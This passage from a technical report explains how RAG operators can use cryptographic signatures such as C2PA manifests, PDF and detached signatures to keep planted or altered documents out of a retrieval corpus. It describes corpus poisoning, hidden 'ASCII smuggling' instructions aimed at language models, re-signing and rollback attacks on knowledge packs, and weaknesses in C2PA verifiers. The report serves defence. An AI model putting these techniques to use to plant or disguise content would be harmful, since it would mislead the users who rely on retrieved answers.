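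The wrapper can also be large. Most selectors take four bytes in UTF-8, so a 10,000-byte manifest adds 10,000 invisible characters and up to 40,000 bytes. If the operator's software splits documents every 1,000 characters without first removing the wrapper, the leaflet produces about ten extra chunks with no readable text. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible.

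### The objection from Unicode

Some of the people who maintain Unicode also criticize the invisible method. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper for the Unicode Technical Committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) argue that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that violates the standard. Unicode has binding rules about which characters a variation selector may follow, and a long string of selectors that encodes data breaks them. They acknowledge that the section with these rules does not explicitly mention conformance, and they ask whether the standard is clear enough.

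Constable and Hadley also report that C2PA chose variation selectors because they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and are still valid Unicode, so people can handle the text as usual while the record of its origin travels with it. They suspect that the European Union's AI Act added urgency, since it requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way. They think that people who work on Unicode would take this requirement to apply to formats such as HTML and PDF, but that regulators might expect marks even in a .txt file.

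The committee had earlier considered a proposal for two new control characters that would declare the use of AI in a text. Its members generally agreed that such information belongs in markup, partly because invisible control characters can disrupt text search and display. Constable and Hadley concede that this argument would probably not have persuaded C2PA, because its wrapper sits at the end of the text and is unlikely to disrupt search or display.

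The committee discussed their paper at its meeting of 21 to 23 January 2026. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026), members raised the issues of fragility and security as well as conformance. They recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned someone to clarify which uses of variation selectors do not conform. They did not ask C2PA to withdraw the method.

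For a RAG operator, the practical risk is that other software removes the wrapper. A developer whose program removes stray selectors can cite Unicode's rules to justify this, and the planned clarification may strengthen that justification.

Condrey (2026) argues in *A Conformant Mechanism for Content Binding in Text Streams* that hidden metadata is a security problem because it has the same structure as attacks such as Trojan Source and GlassWorm, which used invisible characters to hide what code did from reviewers. Condrey, who works at WritersLogic, proposes a visible block of encoded text between two marker lines, a layout similar to that of OpenPGP, a long-established system for signing messages.

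A visible block is uglier, but readers can tell it is there, and no form of Unicode normalisation changes it. A RAG pipeline that does not recognise the block would index it as ordinary text. The proposal's standard form covers only the text before the first block, so a stranger could add a paragraph after the block and the signature would still pass. Operators should therefore index only the text before it. Condrey published the proposal as an individual draft, and no standards body has adopted it.

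### Filters that delete the credential

Attackers can also hide instructions to language models in invisible characters. WritersLogic's *c2pa_text_binding* includes code for one such technique, which its documentation calls "ASCII smuggling". Deleting invisible characters is an obvious defence against it, and general text-cleaning software may delete them for other reasons. Pipelines differ in whether they do this, so operators should test their own by running a signed file through it and checking that the output still contains the wrapper.

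A filter that runs before the signature check removes the credential along with any hidden instructions. The document then looks unsigned, so the software reports no error. An operator using an admission rule would exclude a genuine leaflet and might blame the agency for not signing it.

Making an exception for the wrapper is not enough. Signed text can contain other invisible characters that it needs, such as the joiners that control letter shapes in Persian. Deleting those before the check changes the hash. The following order avoids both problems:

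1. Save the file exactly as it arrived.
2. Find the manifest and verify it against the saved file, using only the normalisation that the format prescribes.
3. Record the result, the signer and the file's hash in the database.
4. Remove the manifest, followed by any invisible characters that the text does not need.
5. Convert the text, scan it for instructions and split it into chunks.

Condrey requires the same sequence for his visible blocks, with software extracting the block before it normalises or otherwise transforms the surrounding text. From step 4 onwards, the agency's signature no longer covers the working text, so the operator needs to protect the chunks another way.

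### One apostrophe

Suppose the leaflet contains this sentence:

You don't need to file if you earn $15,000 or less.

The sentence takes up 51 bytes in UTF-8 with a straight apostrophe. If the agency's website changes the apostrophe to a curly one, which takes three bytes instead of one, the sentence grows to 53 bytes. An accidental double space would make it 52. Either change produces a completely different hash. The verifier cannot distinguish this failure from one caused by somebody changing $15,000 to $25,000, because a hash does not show how much of the text has changed.

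The agency could avoid false alarms by signing a normalised version of the text. The signer and the verifier agree on a rule N that removes unimportant differences, and both compute H(N(T)) instead of H(T). If N straightens apostrophes and collapses repeated spaces into one, all three versions of the sentence have the same hash. The version with $25,000 still fails verification. NFC alone would not fix the apostrophe or the double space.

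The drawback is that an attacker can make any change that N removes without invalidating the signature. Reducing repeated spaces is harmless in most prose, but it can move a figure into a different column of a plain text table. In Python, spaces at the start of a line determine what a program does.

A stronger Unicode form called NFKC is riskier still. It turns raised digits into ordinary ones, so $15,000², where the ² is a footnote mark, becomes $15,0002. A signature over the NFKC form is valid for both versions. An operator who indexes the normalised text would give the model a wrong figure even without an attacker.

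Established systems standardise text fairly little before signing it. OpenPGP's signatures for readable text ignore spaces at the ends of lines. DKIM, which signs email, has a "relaxed" setting that treats a run of spaces as one. Condrey's draft standardises only line endings, though it advises systems that sign text to choose a Unicode form, usually NFC, and apply it both when signing and when verifying.

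The signer and verifier have to implement the rule identically, or the verifier will reject genuine documents. Condrey provides test cases to check this. In one, two short lines are 29 bytes long with Unix line endings and 30 with Windows ones, and both versions must give the same hash after conversion. He also built independent implementations in Python and Rust, which parsed all the test cases the same way. For a leaflet whose figures matter, a rule limited to line endings and NFC is probably the sensible compromise. It would allow the most common technical changes and still flag the curly apostrophe.

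### Signed PDFs and separate signatures

If the agency already issues the leaflet as a PDF, it can use PDF's built-in signatures or embed a C2PA manifest. A built-in signature lists the byte ranges it covers, normally the whole file except the space for the signature itself. This is an inclusion list, the design that C2PA rejected. PDF software can append later changes to the file, outside the listed ranges. The original signature still matches the bytes it covers, so the verifier has to detect the addition.

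A PDF's signature remains valid when the file is copied or emailed, but it doesn't cover text extracted from the file. Many PDFs store characters and their positions on the page but no reliable reading order, so two extraction programs can produce different text from the same signed leaflet. For example, one might read down each column while the other reads across both. The operator therefore has to rely on the program to extract the words correctly. Keeping the original PDF and recording which program extracted the text makes errors easier to trace.

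A detached signature is a separate file that contains a signature over the document. The document does not change, so this works for any format, including JSON and CSV. C2PA supports a similar arrangement, in which an online repository stores the manifest and the web server sends the manifest's address with the document. C2PA's guidance recommends this for files that cannot hold a manifest and for documents older than C2PA. A publisher can also sign one list of hashes for thousands of files, as Debian does for its software packages. The main weakness is that people can copy the document without its signature, and the copy then looks unsigned.

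C2PA's remedy for lost manifests is a soft binding, a fingerprint or hidden mark that still identifies a text after small changes. One of WritersLogic's fingerprints compares the sets of five-word sequences in two texts. It treats the texts as matching if at least 70% of the distinct sequences found in either text appear in both. Suppose a 500-word leaflet has 496 such sequences, all different. Changing $15,000 to $25,000 in one place alters five of them, leaving 491 shared sequences out of 501, or 98%, so the forged leaflet still matches the original.

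A soft binding therefore cannot verify a document, but it can help the operator find the signed original. The operator can then check the original's hash and signature and index that version instead of the copy. C2PA recommends that a person review matches found by fingerprint.

A RAG operator usually wants whole documents from known publishers, so a signature that is easy to check when the file arrives matters more than one that survives copying and pasting. The agency could help most by publishing and signing a plain text or Markdown edition of the leaflet, because the operator could then index the signed words without converting them.

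| Format | Suitable for | Still passes after | Fails or disappears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| External link in HTML | Web pages whose publisher controls the final bytes | Exact copying, while the manifest's address works | Rewriting the HTML, conversion to text, excerpting |
| Inline script in HTML | Web pages that people save or use offline | Exact copying | Rewriting the HTML, conversion to text, excerpting |
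| Block in a comment or front matter | Code, configuration files, XML, Markdown, captions | Copying the whole text without changing a byte | New line endings, reformatting, conversion, excerpting |
| Invisible characters | Plain text that must carry its credential through copy and paste | Copying the whole text between programs that keep the characters | Filters for invisible characters, changed spaces or quotation marks, excerpting |
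| Signed PDF | Leaflets, forms and reports that already exist as PDFs | Exact copying of the file | Rewriting the file, text extraction, excerpting |
| Detached signature | Any file type, older documents, large collections | Exact copying of the document with its signature | Any changed byte, loss of the signature file |
| Signature over normalised text | Text that passes through email or several editors | Changes that the agreed rule removes | All other changes, or a verifier that applies a different rule |

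## Finding out how much of the needed text is signed

Excluding unsigned documents also removes text that currently answers users' questions. The operator can find out how much before adopting the rule by running a signature check on the existing corpus and counting the unsigned documents.

### An audit of the corpus

The check has to run on the original files, because extracting the text destroys most signatures. It should look for every kind of signature the operator might accept, including PDF signatures, separate signature files and C2PA manifests. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three possible results: no credentials found, "valid" and "trusted". An audit needs a fourth result for signatures that fail verification. The operator should also use its own list of accepted signers, because C2PA's trust list covers signing products, not bodies such as tax agencies.

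Counting documents is not enough, because a RAG system retrieves some of them constantly and others never. Suppose the tax corpus holds 10,000 documents and last month's log contains 2,000 questions. At five chunks per question, the system filled 10,000 places in its prompts. For each group of documents, the operator computes

share of retrieval = places filled by the group's chunks / (questions × chunks per question)

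The audit might produce these invented figures:

| Result of the check | Documents | Retrieved places |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | 9,100 (91%) | 5,600 (56%) |
| Signed, but the check fails | 150 (1.5%) | 400 (4%) |
| Valid signature, signer not on the operator's list | 350 (3.5%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Valid signature, accepted signer | 400 (4%) | 3,000 (30%) |

Accepted signers account for only 4% of the documents but 30% of what the model reads. The 30% figure doesn't show how that text is spread across questions. Every question might get one or two chunks from an accepted signer, or 600 questions might get five and the other 1,400 none. An admission rule might be tolerable in the first case, but it would disable most of the service in the second.

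A signed chunk can also be similar to a question without answering it. The operator should draw a random sample of, say, 200 questions, rerun the search over accepted documents only, and have a person judge whether the retrieved chunks contain the answer. If they do for 120 questions, the signed documents can answer about 60% of users' questions, give or take seven percentage points. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) evaluates admission rules similarly, measuring both the evidence left after filtering and the exposure to planted text.

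The log also has biases. Attackers design planted documents to be retrieved often, so any already in the corpus inflate the unsigned share. Rare questions get little weight even when a wrong answer would do serious harm, so the operator may want to sample those separately. A new system has no log, but the operator could use old emails to the agency's helpline instead.

Coverage is often easiest to gain among the unlisted signers. If 800 of this group's 1,000 places come from one statistics office, checking that office's certificate and adding it to the list raises the accepted share from 30% to 38%. Different verifiers may put different signers in this group, because C2PA froze an older, interim trust list on 1 January 2026 and some software may still consult it. *Trust List Information*, a short draft by Paquin, suggests that signers outside C2PA's list add a link to a page about the list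 they do belong to. That would save the auditor some searching, but a forger could add a link too, so the operator would still have to judge the list.

Some documents look unsigned only because software removed their credentials before they reached the operator. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, warns that publishers will probably need to reconfigure content management systems and delivery networks to keep credentials (IPTC, 2026). It also reports that LinkedIn shows a credential symbol on images but strips the credential from the image itself. Fetching fresh copies of the most frequently retrieved documents from their publishers would show how many signatures the operator can recover.

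### Signed text in late 2026

The audit will probably find very little signed text from outside the operator's organisation. Nobody appears to have measured what share of web pages or text documents has a valid credential, so the evidence consists of counts of tools and publishers.

C2PA launched a conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to check that products follow its specification and meet its security requirements. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA does not break down the 54 by media type, and the programme also covers products that only read credentials, so the number that can sign text could be much smaller. In July 2026, IPTC listed seven conforming products that newsrooms can build into their publishing systems. Two appear from their names to be video services, and one comes from Encypher, which sells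 text signing. As far as IPTC knew, only one of the seven, from Trufo, had built-in support for the identity assertions that name a publisher.

IPTC also maintains a list of verified news publishers and their certificates. It has named at least six: the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, Agence France-Presse and France Télévisions. The certificates confirm a publisher's identity, and IPTC does not judge its editorial position. Listed publishers don't necessarily sign everything they issue. According to IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA*, France Télévisions was the first news provider to sign its daily news output routinely, which is video of its 1pm and 8pm programmes. The examples of signed content linked from IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* are videos and still images. IPTC signs the images in its own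 blog posts but doesn't mention signing the text.

An operator who accepted all six publishers would therefore gain signed broadcasts and pictures but, on this evidence, few or no signed articles.

Publishers have had more reason to sign pictures than text. TikTok reads credentials on uploaded files to label AI-generated content, and LinkedIn displays them on images and videos, but IPTC gives no example of a platform that uses them on articles. The specification has also supported text for less than a year. The price of a certificate is a smaller obstacle. IPTC says a publisher's identity certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the cost of signing to come from adding it to the newsroom's production system.

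### Laws and gazettes

The best supply of signed public text is older than C2PA. The US Government Publishing Office began signing PDFs of federal documents in 2008. The European Union publishes its laws in the *Official Journal*, whose electronic edition has been the legally authentic one since July 2013 and carries an electronic signature.

Neither system uses C2PA manifests, so an audit that looks only for manifests would count all these documents as unsigned. A PDF's signature also doesn't cover the plain text or XML edition of a law, which a developer may prefer because it is easier to split into chunks. Gazettes mostly contain legislation, but a user who asks when to file a return probably needs the agency's leaflet more than the statute. There seems to be no public count of how many leaflets and guides government bodies sign. The government example in C2PA's guidance is a US Department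 of Defense media service that displays credentials on images.

### A legal duty to mark AI-generated text

The main legal pressure to mark text applies to AI-generated content and comes from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable way. Under the current dates, given in Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day and older systems had until 2 December 2026, so the duty now applies to both. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, nobody has to go back and label content generated before 2 August. Much of the AI-written text already in a corpus may therefore stay unmarked.

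A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 sets out how providers can comply. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) treats text differently depending on its format. Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file generally needs both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, meaning a bare sequence of characters, needs only the watermark because it "cannot transport metadata". Very short text is exempt, but anything longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs a watermark, even though detection may be less reliable at that length.

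C2PA's invisible characters can carry metadata in plain text, but the code gives AI companies little legal reason to use them. The code still keeps plain text within the marking duty, although Constable and Hadley reported in January 2026 that Microsoft would argue for excluding it from enforcement.

For a RAG operator, a watermark is a poor substitute for a signature. It is a hidden pattern in the text, and recognising it requires the AI company's detector. The code lets companies restrict their detectors for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and researchers.

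Signed metadata in PDFs and web pages will be easier to read, and it may often take the form of a C2PA manifest. The code encourages companies to use relevant standards when recording richer information about a file's origin, which IPTC (2026) interprets as a reference to C2PA and the identity assertions built on it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how such a manifest records AI use in a field called digitalSourceType, which has one value for files created entirely by a trained model and others for partial AI content or human edits. None of these values indicates whether the file's contents are correct.

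A compliant AI system can produce a false tax leaflet as a PDF with a genuine signature from a trusted product. If a rule based on the audit admitted every trusted credential, it would accept that leaflet and reject the tax charity's accurate, human-written page. In the audit, the operator should count the leaflet under the AI product that signed it, whatever agency the text names, and record the source type in a separate field.

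Publishers have their own duty to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) reports that this duty covers content that has had no human review or editorial control. A tax agency whose staff check and edit an AI draft would probably not have to label it. Article 50 does not require anyone to sign text that people write, so the law may increase the signed share of AI-generated documents faster than the signed share of the human-written documents many operators want.

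### Signing documents at intake

An operator has to wait for publishers to sign documents on the open web, but it can sign the documents itself inside a company or agency. It will probably need to add the signing tools. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the retrieval services of four large vendors, including AWS, OpenAI and Google, and found that they return citations or source addresses but that none provides cryptographic provenance for the corpus.

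The best time to sign a document is when someone responsible for it approves it. If the tax agency runs the RAG system, its publishing software can sign the leaflet as soon as the editor approves the final text. The signature then links the document to the body that issued it.

For everything else, the operator can sign at intake. The software hashes the original file and writes a short record containing the hash, the file's source, the collection time and the result of any check on the publisher's signature. It then signs the record with a key that the storage system cannot use. The operator can later check that the stored file has not changed since intake.

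An intake signature proves nothing about what happened to a file before it was signed. If the crawler collects a forged leaflet, the software signs it as it would the genuine one, and the forgery still passes verification a year later. The web address in the record is the operator's own statement of where the file came from. *Signed but Steerable* similarly notes that a signature on an embedding vector can expose later tampering, but not a compromised signer or a malicious writer whose output gets signed. A company insider can be such a writer. If the software signs every file in a shared folder, anyone who can save a file there can get it signed, so a second person should approve additions.

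Intake signatures can also make an audit look far better than it should. The operator in the example could sign all 10,000 documents overnight and report full coverage. But planted and genuine documents would then be equally likely to have a signature, so by Bayes' rule the signature would not change the odds that a document is planted. The audit needs a separate row for files signed only at intake.

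Human review can give the operator's signature more weight, and staff can use the retrieval counts to decide which documents to review first. Suppose 500 of the unsigned documents fill 4,000 of the 5,600 unsigned places. If staff trace those 500 to their publishers, check them and sign them with a key reserved for reviewed documents, the share of places filled by reviewed or accepted documents rises from 30% to 70%. Reviewing the 500 would take a small team a few weeks, whereas reviewing all 9,100 could take a year.

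An intake signature should accompany the publisher's signature, not replace it. IPTC advises news organisations to remove earlier credentials at publication and add their own, partly to protect sources whose location or identity the old ones might reveal. A RAG operator, by contrast, usually needs to keep the publisher's signature, because it is the only cryptographic evidence from before intake.

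With intake records, the operator can also trace files from publishers that sign nothing. If the tax charity discovers that intruders controlled its website from 3 to 9 May, the operator can use the recorded addresses and times to find and withdraw every file collected from the site that week.

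## Verifying documents on the way in, and what it costs

An intake record has a field for the result of checking the publisher's signature. A reliable check takes seven steps, and software that skips one may accept a document it should have refused.

### From the raw file to a stored verdict

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026) lists the phases of validation but does not prescribe an order, although some phases depend on the results of others. The sequence below works for C2PA manifests and, with small changes, for other kinds of signature. The software must process the file exactly as it arrived.

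To find the signature, the software first searches the places inside the file where the format allows a manifest. It then tries any external address given by the file or the web server, and finally looks for a file with the same name and a .c2pa extension. PDF signatures and detached signature files need a separate search. Under C2PA's rules, a file with two manifest stores generally counts as having none, so a tool that mistakenly adds a second store can make a signed file look unsigned. PDFs are an exception, because each saved update can have its own store. If the manifest is on another server that does not respond, the software should record that it could not check the document and try again later.

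Next, the software recomputes the hash, skipping only the bytes that the manifest excludes. C2PA has an informational code for a manifest that excludes anything besides the manifest store. The code is easy to overlook because the hash still matches, but an operator should either refuse such a file or keep the excluded bytes out of the index. If the hash does not match, somebody may have changed the file or the software may have found the wrong manifest, and C2PA notes that a verifier cannot tell which. A wrong manifest is plausible when, for example, an agency has updated its leaflet but not the manifest at a separate address.

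The software then checks the signature using the public key in the certificate that the manifest declares. If this check fails, the claim or the signature has changed since signing, through damage or tampering. The software must not try other keys until one fits, and an experiment with knowledge packs, described below, shows why. To avoid ambiguity, C2PA requires verifiers to reject a signature that comes with two signing credentials, even if the two are identical.

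A signature made with a forger's own key would pass all the earlier checks, so the verifier next traces the certificate back to the trust list. One authority signed the agency's certificate, and a higher authority may have signed that authority's certificate. The manifest contains the whole chain except the last certificate, called the trust anchor, which the verifier must already have. If an anchor has start and end dates, the verifier must not use it outside them. The verifier also checks the certificate's permitted purpose, since a certificate for issuing timestamps may not be used to sign documents.

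C2PA also lets verifiers keep an "address book" of individual certificates that the user has chosen to trust. This suits a RAG operator, who can add the tax agency's certificate without trusting everyone else the same authority has certified. Certificates in the address book cannot be used to validate other certificates.

The fifth step is to check the timestamp and revocation. If the manifest has a valid timestamp from an authority on a separate trust list, the software judges the signer's certificate as of that time. Otherwise, it ignores any timestamp and uses the current date, so a faulty timestamp does not directly cause rejection. Suppose the agency's certificate is valid throughout 2026 and the agency signs the leaflet in March. In February 2027, the unchanged leaflet passes if it has a valid timestamp and fails otherwise.

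A verifier can check revocation without a network call by reading a status response that the signer's software obtained from the certificate authority and put in the manifest. A response from the day of signing cannot show a later revocation, so the verifier has to query the authority to find one. C2PA makes this query optional because it could reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A verifier that skips the query records an informational code, and the manifest can still count as "Trusted". A RAG operator checking thousands of public documents in a batch has little privacy to lose and should turn the query on.

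The sixth step is to check the version and expiry. For a knowledge pack, the verifier compares the signed sequence number with the installed version, and the signed expiry date with the clock. An ordinary leaflet usually has neither a sequence number nor an expiry date, so the operator can record the latest issue date it has accepted for each title and send anything older to a person for review.

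Finally, the software stores the verdict with the file's hash. The verdict should include more than "passed". C2PA's results format separates success, informational and failure codes, and has optional fields for the version of the specification and the trust list that the verifier used. The operator should fill in both fields and add the signer and the time of the check. Then, if a trust list changes, the operator can recheck only the documents that depended on it.

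### Unsigned, invalid and unlisted documents

Software often reduces the outcome to pass or fail, but documents fail for reasons that call for different responses.

| Result | Possible causes | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | The publisher never signed it, or somebody removed the signature | Look for a signed original, then apply the rule for unsigned documents |
| Could not check | The server with the manifest or the revocation status did not respond | Keep it out of the index for now and try again |
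| Invalid: the hash or signature does not match | Reformatting, the wrong manifest, tampering | Fetch a fresh copy from the publisher |
| Invalid: the certificate had expired or been revoked | No usable timestamp, a stolen key | Ask the publisher for a newly signed copy |
| Valid but unlisted | An honest publisher not yet on the list, a forger | Find out who the signer is before trusting the name |
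| Valid and listed, but old | A superseded edition, an attempt to bring one back | Keep the newer edition |

An invalid signature is probably more often the result of an accident than an attack, even though it looks more alarming than a missing one. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not prevent someone from removing a manifest completely, so an attacker who changes $15,000 to $25,000 in a signed leaflet would do better to delete the signature than to leave one that fails. Web servers and file converters break signatures by accident and leave them in the file. The operator should still trust a file with an invalid signature no more than an unsigned one, and the system must not cite the agency as its source. C2PA similarly requires software that displays data from an invalid manifest to include a warning not to attribute the data to the signer.

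A valid signature from an unlisted signer deserves more suspicion than the word "valid" suggests. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes re-signing attacks, in which an attacker replaces a manifest with one that contains altered statements. Doing this to the tax leaflet would produce the kind of forgery described earlier, which only the trust list can catch.

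C2PA's implementation guidance gives a similar example. Mallory takes a video of civil unrest that Alice made years earlier, replaces her manifest with his own, and passes the video off as recent. A news producer uses a fingerprint of the video to find Alice's manifest, sees its earlier timestamp, and rejects Mallory's account. A RAG operator could use text fingerprints to catch a re-signed leaflet in the same way.

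Most unlisted signers may be publishers that the operator has not yet considered. C2PA's specification lists an untrusted signer as a failure code, alongside a hash mismatch. An operator who treats every failure code as tampering would raise a false alarm over a statistics office's document just because nobody had added the office's certificate to the trust list.

### Nine bad knowledge packs

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* shows how much a verifier can miss if it checks only signatures and hashes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis built two verifiers for signed knowledge packs on a Raspberry Pi. The simple one accepted a pack if any key in its trust store had signed it and every file matched its hash. The store held the publisher's current key and an earlier, revoked one.

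The layered verifier accepted only the key that the pack's manifest declared, and only if nobody had revoked it. It also required a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, and vectors from the embedding model on the device. The researchers gave both verifiers a valid update and nine bad ones.

| Bad pack | What could happen if the device loaded it | Simple verifier | Layered verifier |
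|---|---|---|---|
| Older version (rollback) | Users get superseded information again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again (replay) | The device reinstalls a version as if it were new | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Users get information past the publisher's cut-off date | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for another embedding model | Question vectors and stored vectors do not correspond, so searches go wrong | Accepted | Rejected |
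| Signed with a revoked key | A thief can supply the corpus | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | A thief can supply the corpus under a false label | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Anyone can supply the corpus | Rejected | Rejected |
| Modified passage | The model reads altered text | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Vectors lead to the wrong passages | Rejected | Rejected |

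The simple verifier accepted six of the nine, while the layered one rejected all nine and accepted the valid update. The layered verifier took a median of 4.55 milliseconds on the valid pack, compared with 4.53 for the simple one. Comparing a few numbers and dates takes almost no time once the software has read and hashed the files, so speed is no reason to leave these checks out.

The sixth attack in the table came from a mistake in the researchers' own code. Their original layered verifier tried every trusted key until one matched the signature, then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. Suppose a thief has the old key, A, and the publisher now uses key B. The thief signs a pack with A but writes "B" in the manifest. The verifier matches the signature to A, checks whether B has been revoked, and accepts the pack because B has not. Each check worked, but the two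 checks were applied to different keys. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, changed the verifier to try only the declared key, added the case to their tests, and reran them all.

Such errors are easy to make, even for specialists. CodSpeed, a service that measures software performance, lists a proposed change to C2PA's official library that is described as correcting how the library validates signatures on revocation responses. A test set of genuine documents would not have exposed the mismatch between A and B, so operators should test their verifier with documents that ought to fail, including one for each failure in their own policy.

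The perfect score shows that the layered checks work as intended, but the researchers chose attacks that their checks could address. Their verifier also accepted the validly signed poisoned pack described earlier. They name several assumptions that they didn't test:

- An attacker cannot reset the device's record of the installed sequence number. Otherwise, an old pack would look new.
- Updates to the trust store and revocation notices are themselves authenticated.
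- The device loads the same bytes that it verified. If an attacker can swap the file between the two steps, the check is worthless.
- A crash during an update does not leave the device with a new pack and an old version number, or the reverse.

The expiry check depends on a correct clock, which an isolated device may lack. Sequence numbers work without a clock, but a device cannot use them to tell whether someone is withholding newer packs. The Update Framework, a system for software updates that the study draws on, addresses withholding with separately signed metadata about the latest release. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no standard that combines all these protections for RAG, and no peer-reviewed study of rollback attacks on RAG corpora.

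### A security analysis of C2PA

A careful operator can follow C2PA's specification and still be exposed to its weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines version 2.2 of the specification, several verifiers and the programme that certifies products. Most of the eleven researchers are from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one each from the US National Security Agency and the company Hacker Factor. Part of the work used formal methods, in which researchers describe a protocol mathematically and search for ways an attacker could make the two sides disagree.

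According to the researchers, C2PA is supposed to guarantee that verifiers can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They add three goals that they consider essential: signer and verifier should agree on the timestamp, verifiers should agree with one another, and any change to the file should be detectable. They conclude that C2PA meets none of these five goals.

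The disagreement over timestamps arises because the agency's software signs the claim before it obtains the timestamp. The signed data therefore doesn't refer to the timestamp, and anyone with the file can replace the timestamp with another. Golaszewski and colleagues did this with an image, and verifiers displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original.

An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so an attacker who relies on one can make a signature look newer than it is, but not older. While the agency's certificate is valid, the attacker could give the old $15,000 leaflet a later timestamp than the $16,000 leaflet that replaced it, and a system that prefers recent documents would choose the old one. A new timestamp dated after the certificate expired or was revoked could also make a genuine leaflet fail verification.

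The replacement timestamp still accurately shows that the signature existed by the stated time, but not when the agency signed. Operators should therefore use timestamps to judge certificates and take the issue date from the signed text or from a signed assertion, which Golaszewski and colleagues recommend for this purpose.

The researchers' finding on revocation is more serious, because a verifier that doesn't report a revoked certificate can let forgeries in. The photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers later checked the image, Adobe's verifier reported a valid signature and Verifieddit, another conforming verifier, reported an invalid one, but neither reported the revocation.

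C2PA makes the online revocation query optional to protect the privacy of the person checking the file, and it bars signing software from using revocation lists because they can be long and slow to download. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that lists protect privacy better than queries do, because a verifier that downloads an authority's entire list does not reveal which certificate it is checking. A RAG operator is unusually well placed to handle revocation, since it may accept only a few hundred signers and can keep its own list of certificates it no longer accepts.

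The Nikon image also shows that verifiers are inconsistent. The researchers found that one tool could call an image valid while another called it invalid, and that tools could even disagree about whether AI had generated it. They blame missing information such as version numbers, permissive rules, and a certification programme that relies largely on what companies report about their own products. An operator should choose one verifier, record its version and settings, and rerun a fixed set of test files before each upgrade. Otherwise, a routine update could change which documents enter the corpus.

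To test changes outside the hash, the researchers used a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which had excluded the GPS location from the hash. They changed the location, and a conforming verifier displayed the false one without detecting the change. C2PA permits such exclusions so that people can remove private details after signing. Publishers of tax leaflets have little need for that, so an operator can reasonably refuse text files that exclude more than the manifest.

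Documents can fail verification when a certificate expires, even without an attacker. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. An operator that regularly rechecks its corpus could lose genuine documents this way. It should keep the earlier result and the date of that check so that staff can tell an expired certificate from an altered file.

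C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the analysis. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggested changes, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence.

That advice applies less to an operator who controls the verifier. The operator can require a revocation check, refuse extra exclusions and accept only named signers, which addresses much of what the researchers found. Ordinary users of a public checking tool can't do any of this. Even the operator can't fix the replaceable timestamp, because only a change by the signer would bind the date to the content.

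### Processing time and storage

The cryptography takes little time. Over 20 runs on the Raspberry Pi, verifying a knowledge pack took a median of 4.4 milliseconds and a maximum of 6.4, including reading and hashing its two files. Computing embedding vectors for the pack's 950 passages took 28.8 minutes, almost 400,000 times as long. A publisher can therefore build a pack on a fast machine, so that the device only has to verify it and spend about 2.7 seconds loading it.

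This ratio makes verification look like a smaller share of processing time than it would often be, for two reasons. First, one signature covered all 950 passages, whereas each document from the open web needs its own check. Second, a Raspberry Pi is slow at embedding, at about 1.8 seconds per passage. A server a thousand times faster would embed a ten-passage document in 18 milliseconds, and a 6-millisecond check would add a third to that.

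The figure of 6 milliseconds comes from Patil, who estimated the cost per document for *RAGShield*. About 5 milliseconds go on cleaning the text, 1 on the hash and only 0.1 on the signature. Storage comes to 32 bytes for the hash, 96 for the signature data and 256 for other metadata, or 384 bytes in all. For 100,000 documents:

100,000 × 6 ms = 600 seconds = 10 minutes

100,000 × 384 bytes = 38.4 million bytes, or about 38 MB

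Patil's prototype used a simpler calculation with a shared secret instead of real signatures, and the tests ran on 500 passages. Real signatures would hardly change the time estimate. If each took ten times as long, at 1 millisecond, the total would rise to only about 7 milliseconds. The storage estimate is less certain, because Patil's record is much smaller than a C2PA manifest, which also contains the certificate chain and may include a timestamp and revocation responses. At 4,213 bytes each, the size in C2PA's example, 100,000 manifests would take up about 421 MB, eleven times Patil's figure but still a small part of an ordinary disk. No survey of manifest sizes for text seems to exist.

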